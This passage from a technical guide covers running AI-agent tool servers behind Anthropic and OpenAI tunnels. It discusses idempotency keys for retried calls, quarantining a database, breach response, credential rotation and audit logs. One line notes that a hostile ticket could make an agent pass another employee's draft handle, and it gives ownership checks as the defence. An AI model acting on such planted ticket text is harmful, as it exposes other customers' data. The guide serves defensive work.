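4. The harness reports a failure, and the model calls the function again.
5. The second call reaches another replica, and the tool server creates order 7732.

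The customer gets two kits. From the vendor's side, a lost reply looks the same as a request that never arrived.

Model Context Protocol doesn't undo the first order. Under the July revision, a tool server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and "should" stop work as soon as practical, but it isn't required to stop. The server also must not send any more messages about the cancelled request, so it can't use its response to that request to report that it has already created the order.

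An earlier version of the protocol let a client resume a broken stream. The July revision removed that feature and requires the client to resend the request with a new request ID, so the tool server can't use the ID to recognise the second call as a repeat.

The manufacturer needs a separate identifier for the action itself, called an idempotency key, that stays the same however many times the request is sent. For example, the ordering function could require the ticket number and build the key "ticket-5512-replacement" from it. The tool server would save the key and the order in the same database transaction. If the key arrives again, the server returns order 7731 instead of creating another order.

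All replicas have to check keys in the same database, and the database should reject duplicates itself in case two copies of a call arrive at the same time. The server should also check that the user and the order details match the original request. Otherwise, someone who guessed a key might receive another customer's saved result.

The model shouldn't generate the key, because it might generate a different one on the second attempt. A key based on the ticket would block even a second replacement that the customer needs, so an employee should be able to approve an exception.

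Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting an order's status to "cancelled" twice has the same effect as doing it once, but reducing its quantity by ten twice removes twenty. A tool's description can include a hint that repeated calls are safe. Model Context Protocol (2026) tells clients not to trust such hints unless they trust the server, since a careless or malicious supplier can mark any tool as safe to repeat.

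Since version 0.0.11, OpenAI's client has enforced a deadline for each response and dropped replies that arrive late. According to OpenAI, it also avoids resending a notification when it's unclear whether the first copy arrived. The model can still make a new call after a timeout, so the ordering function needs its own protection against repeated calls.

Failover can lose information that a tool server was keeping between calls. Before July, a server running on several machines often had to send each session back to the same machine or keep session data in a shared store. Model Context Protocol (2026) says that any machine can now handle a request, because each request contains the protocol information needed to process it. The server may still need to keep other data between calls, such as a half-finished order.

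The server creates a handle, such as "draft-83", and the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument. Drafts can also reduce duplicate orders. The agent creates a draft with one call and confirms it with another, and confirming the same draft twice creates only one order. If the reply to the first call is lost, the worst result is an abandoned draft.

The replicas must keep drafts in shared storage. Because a draft's handle passes through the agent's context, a hostile ticket could make the agent use someone else's handle, so the server should check that the draft belongs to the employee making the request.

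### Keeping a closed tunnel closed

A basic health check can't distinguish a client that crashed from one that an administrator stopped. If the manufacturer closes tunnel B because it suspects a break-in, the failover software may send the same order lookups through the backup tunnel within seconds.

The software therefore needs a third state besides "up" and "down". An administrator could mark the customer database as "quarantined", and the software would refuse to use any path to it. Only a named person should be able to lift the quarantine. The mark has to apply to the database rather than to tunnel B, or the paths through the backup and the worker would remain open.

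Programs that restart crashed software can undo a shutdown too. Anthropic's Docker configuration restarts the tunnel containers after a crash but leaves them off if someone stopped them. Kubernetes automatically replaces a deleted container as long as the deployment specifies one, so Anthropic's Kubernetes instructions are to remove the whole installation. A deployment tool that reapplies the company's settings every hour could still reinstall it.

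Each way of shutting off access leaves something else working.

| Action | What it stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one tunnel client | Calls through that machine | Other replicas, including a thief's copy |
| Replace an Anthropic tunnel token | New connections with the old token | Connectors that are already online |
| Archive an Anthropic tunnel | Calls to that tunnel's domain | Other tunnels and the worker |
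| Revoke an employee's access token | Calls that need this token, once the tool server learns of the change | The tool server's own database account |
| Disable the tool server's database account | New queries through that server from any path | Direct connections with other accounts |

Disabling the database account is often the best way to shut off access in an emergency, because it works whichever tunnel the request came through. Employees who use the order system directly can keep working if their program has a separate account. The database administrator should also close any open connections, since disabling an account may not end them.

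The manufacturer shouldn't rely only on another company's console to shut off a tunnel. Cloudflare reported that its dashboard and related interfaces were fully or partly unavailable for an hour on 12 September 2025, while it continued to serve cached files. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists another partial outage of the dashboard on 26 November. Anthropic's customers archive tunnels through Anthropic, but that step may depend on Cloudflare's systems. An administrator can stop the client, block its outgoing connections or disable the database account without help from either company.

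OpenAI warns that a new role may take up to 30 minutes to take effect, so anyone who might need to delete a tunnel in an emergency should already have the role that allows it.

### Responding to a breach

Suppose an administrator discovers that someone has copied the folder containing tunnel B's token and private keys. Anthropic tells customers to stop the tunnel software before they archive the tunnel. For Docker, the emergency command stops the software at once instead of giving it the usual 30 seconds to finish.

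That order could briefly help the thief if they are running a connector with the stolen token, because Cloudflare may treat it as another replica. Once the manufacturer's own connectors stop, the thief's is the only one left and could receive every call until someone detaches the tool servers or archives the tunnel. Anthropic doesn't mention this risk, but it follows from the way Cloudflare retries with the remaining replicas. If credentials have been stolen, the manufacturer should archive the tunnel first or have two people each do one of the steps at the same time. If an intruder is active on the tunnel machine, stopping the software is more urgent.

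Stopping the software can also destroy evidence. The Docker command that stops it also removes the containers and, by default, their logs. Reviewing those logs is the last step in Anthropic's instructions, so the manufacturer should send copies of the logs to another machine during normal operation.

With that in place, the response might go as follows:

1. One administrator archives tunnel B while another stops its software on every host. They mark the customer database as quarantined so that nothing switches to a backup.
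2. They detach the tool servers from all agent sessions and disable the tool server's database account.
3. They contact Anthropic and ask it to preserve its records of the tunnel.
4. They revoke the access tokens that passed through the tunnel. Some tool servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a stolen token may keep working until it expires.
5. They review the logs from the earliest possible date of the theft, looking for missing calls, false answers and unexpected orders.
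6. They build a new tunnel on a clean machine, with new keys and a new certificate authority, and lift the quarantine after testing it.

The new tunnel has a different domain, so an administrator must update every agent that used the old one. The administrator must also delete the old credentials. Anthropic lists this as a separate step for Kubernetes, after uninstalling the software.

To shut off an OpenAI tunnel, the manufacturer would revoke the client's API key and either delete the tunnel or remove it from the organisations and workspaces that can use it. If the manufacturer only stopped the legitimate client, a thief's client could collect all the remaining calls, as with Anthropic.

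If the intruder attacked the worker instead, the manufacturer should check the waiting jobs before reconnecting the worker, much as Kaseya cleared its queue before restarting.

### Replacing credentials without an outage

Companies should also replace credentials on a schedule, since they may never discover a theft. The two kinds of Anthropic tunnel credential behave differently during a planned change.

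Certificate authorities can overlap, so an administrator can register a new one, move each proxy to a certificate signed by the new authority, and then remove the old one. The proxy loads a new certificate without restarting. Customers have to track expiry dates themselves, but they can schedule a command that renews a certificate only when fewer than 30 days remain.

The tunnel token has no such overlap. Once an administrator replaces it in Anthropic's console, a connector that restarts can't reconnect until it has the new token. Anthropic tells customers to restart the connector on every host with the new token. The change is complete only when all the old connections are closed, including any opened by someone who stole the old token.

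On 21 April, some new tunnel connections failed between 04:08 and 06:45 UTC, according to Cloudflare (2026). A company that restarted all its connectors during that period as part of a routine change could have caused an outage. It is safer to restart one host, wait for its log to show four registered connections, and send a test call before restarting the next.

For OpenAI's client, the manufacturer could create a second API key, move the replicas to it one at a time, and then revoke the first. Giving each replica its own key would let the manufacturer cut off one machine without stopping the rest.

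### Reconstructing what happened

After an incident, the manufacturer needs to connect an employee's question to the tool call it caused, the machine that handled the call and the change in the database, but no single log contains all four.

The compliance events that ChatGPT customers receive don't include an OpenAI tunnel's own traffic, including the tunnel client's sign-ins. ChatGPT still records when someone uses the app connected through the tunnel, or links or unlinks an account. A company with only these events could see that an employee used the order app, but not which copy of the tunnel client received the request.

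| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What did the agent ask for, and what answer did it receive? | The vendor's session transcript |
| Did someone change or delete an OpenAI tunnel? | OpenAI's audit log |
| Which OpenAI client handled the call? | The instance ID in each client's own log |
| Did the call reach Anthropic's proxy? | The proxy logs from every replica |
| Whose authority did the call use? | The tool server's log |
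| What changed? | The database log |

Companies that run their own Cloudflare tunnels can also use a session log, described in Cloudflare's *Protect Quick Tunnels with email authentication*, that records which tunnel and replica received the traffic. Anthropic's customers may need to ask Anthropic for equivalent records, because Anthropic manages the carrier's side of their tunnels.

Failover makes these records harder to compare. If one proxy handled 25 lookups and its replica handled 14, the transcript should contain 39. An investigator who checked only the first proxy's log would find 14 calls missing and might suspect a thief. If the transcript contains 41 and both logs are complete, two calls may have gone elsewhere.

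Request IDs are a poor way to match entries because they change when a client retries, and two sessions can use the same one. OpenAI's version 0.0.14 fixed a problem that arose when a later session reused an ID after an earlier timeout. The manufacturer could instead record the idempotency key for every action that changes something and, for lookups, a trace ID, which each program copies from one request to the next. The July revision of the protocol documents how to pass a trace ID along. But the vendor's side creates the trace ID, so an intruder there could falsify it. The gateway should therefore add its own identifier.

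The logs also have to last long enough. Anthropic's Docker configuration keeps at most three 10-megabyte log files for each container, which is enough for about 60,000 entries if each takes 500 bytes. Someone who can send enough calls could push out the evidence of an earlier theft. Copying entries to a separate machine as they are written prevents this, as long as the tunnel machine can add entries there but not delete them.

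The central log shouldn't become another copy of the customer database. OpenAI's client doesn't log raw web traffic by default. The manufacturer could record the time, employee, function, order number and decision, but not the order itself. For contracts, it could also record the release rule that allowed each summary to leave.
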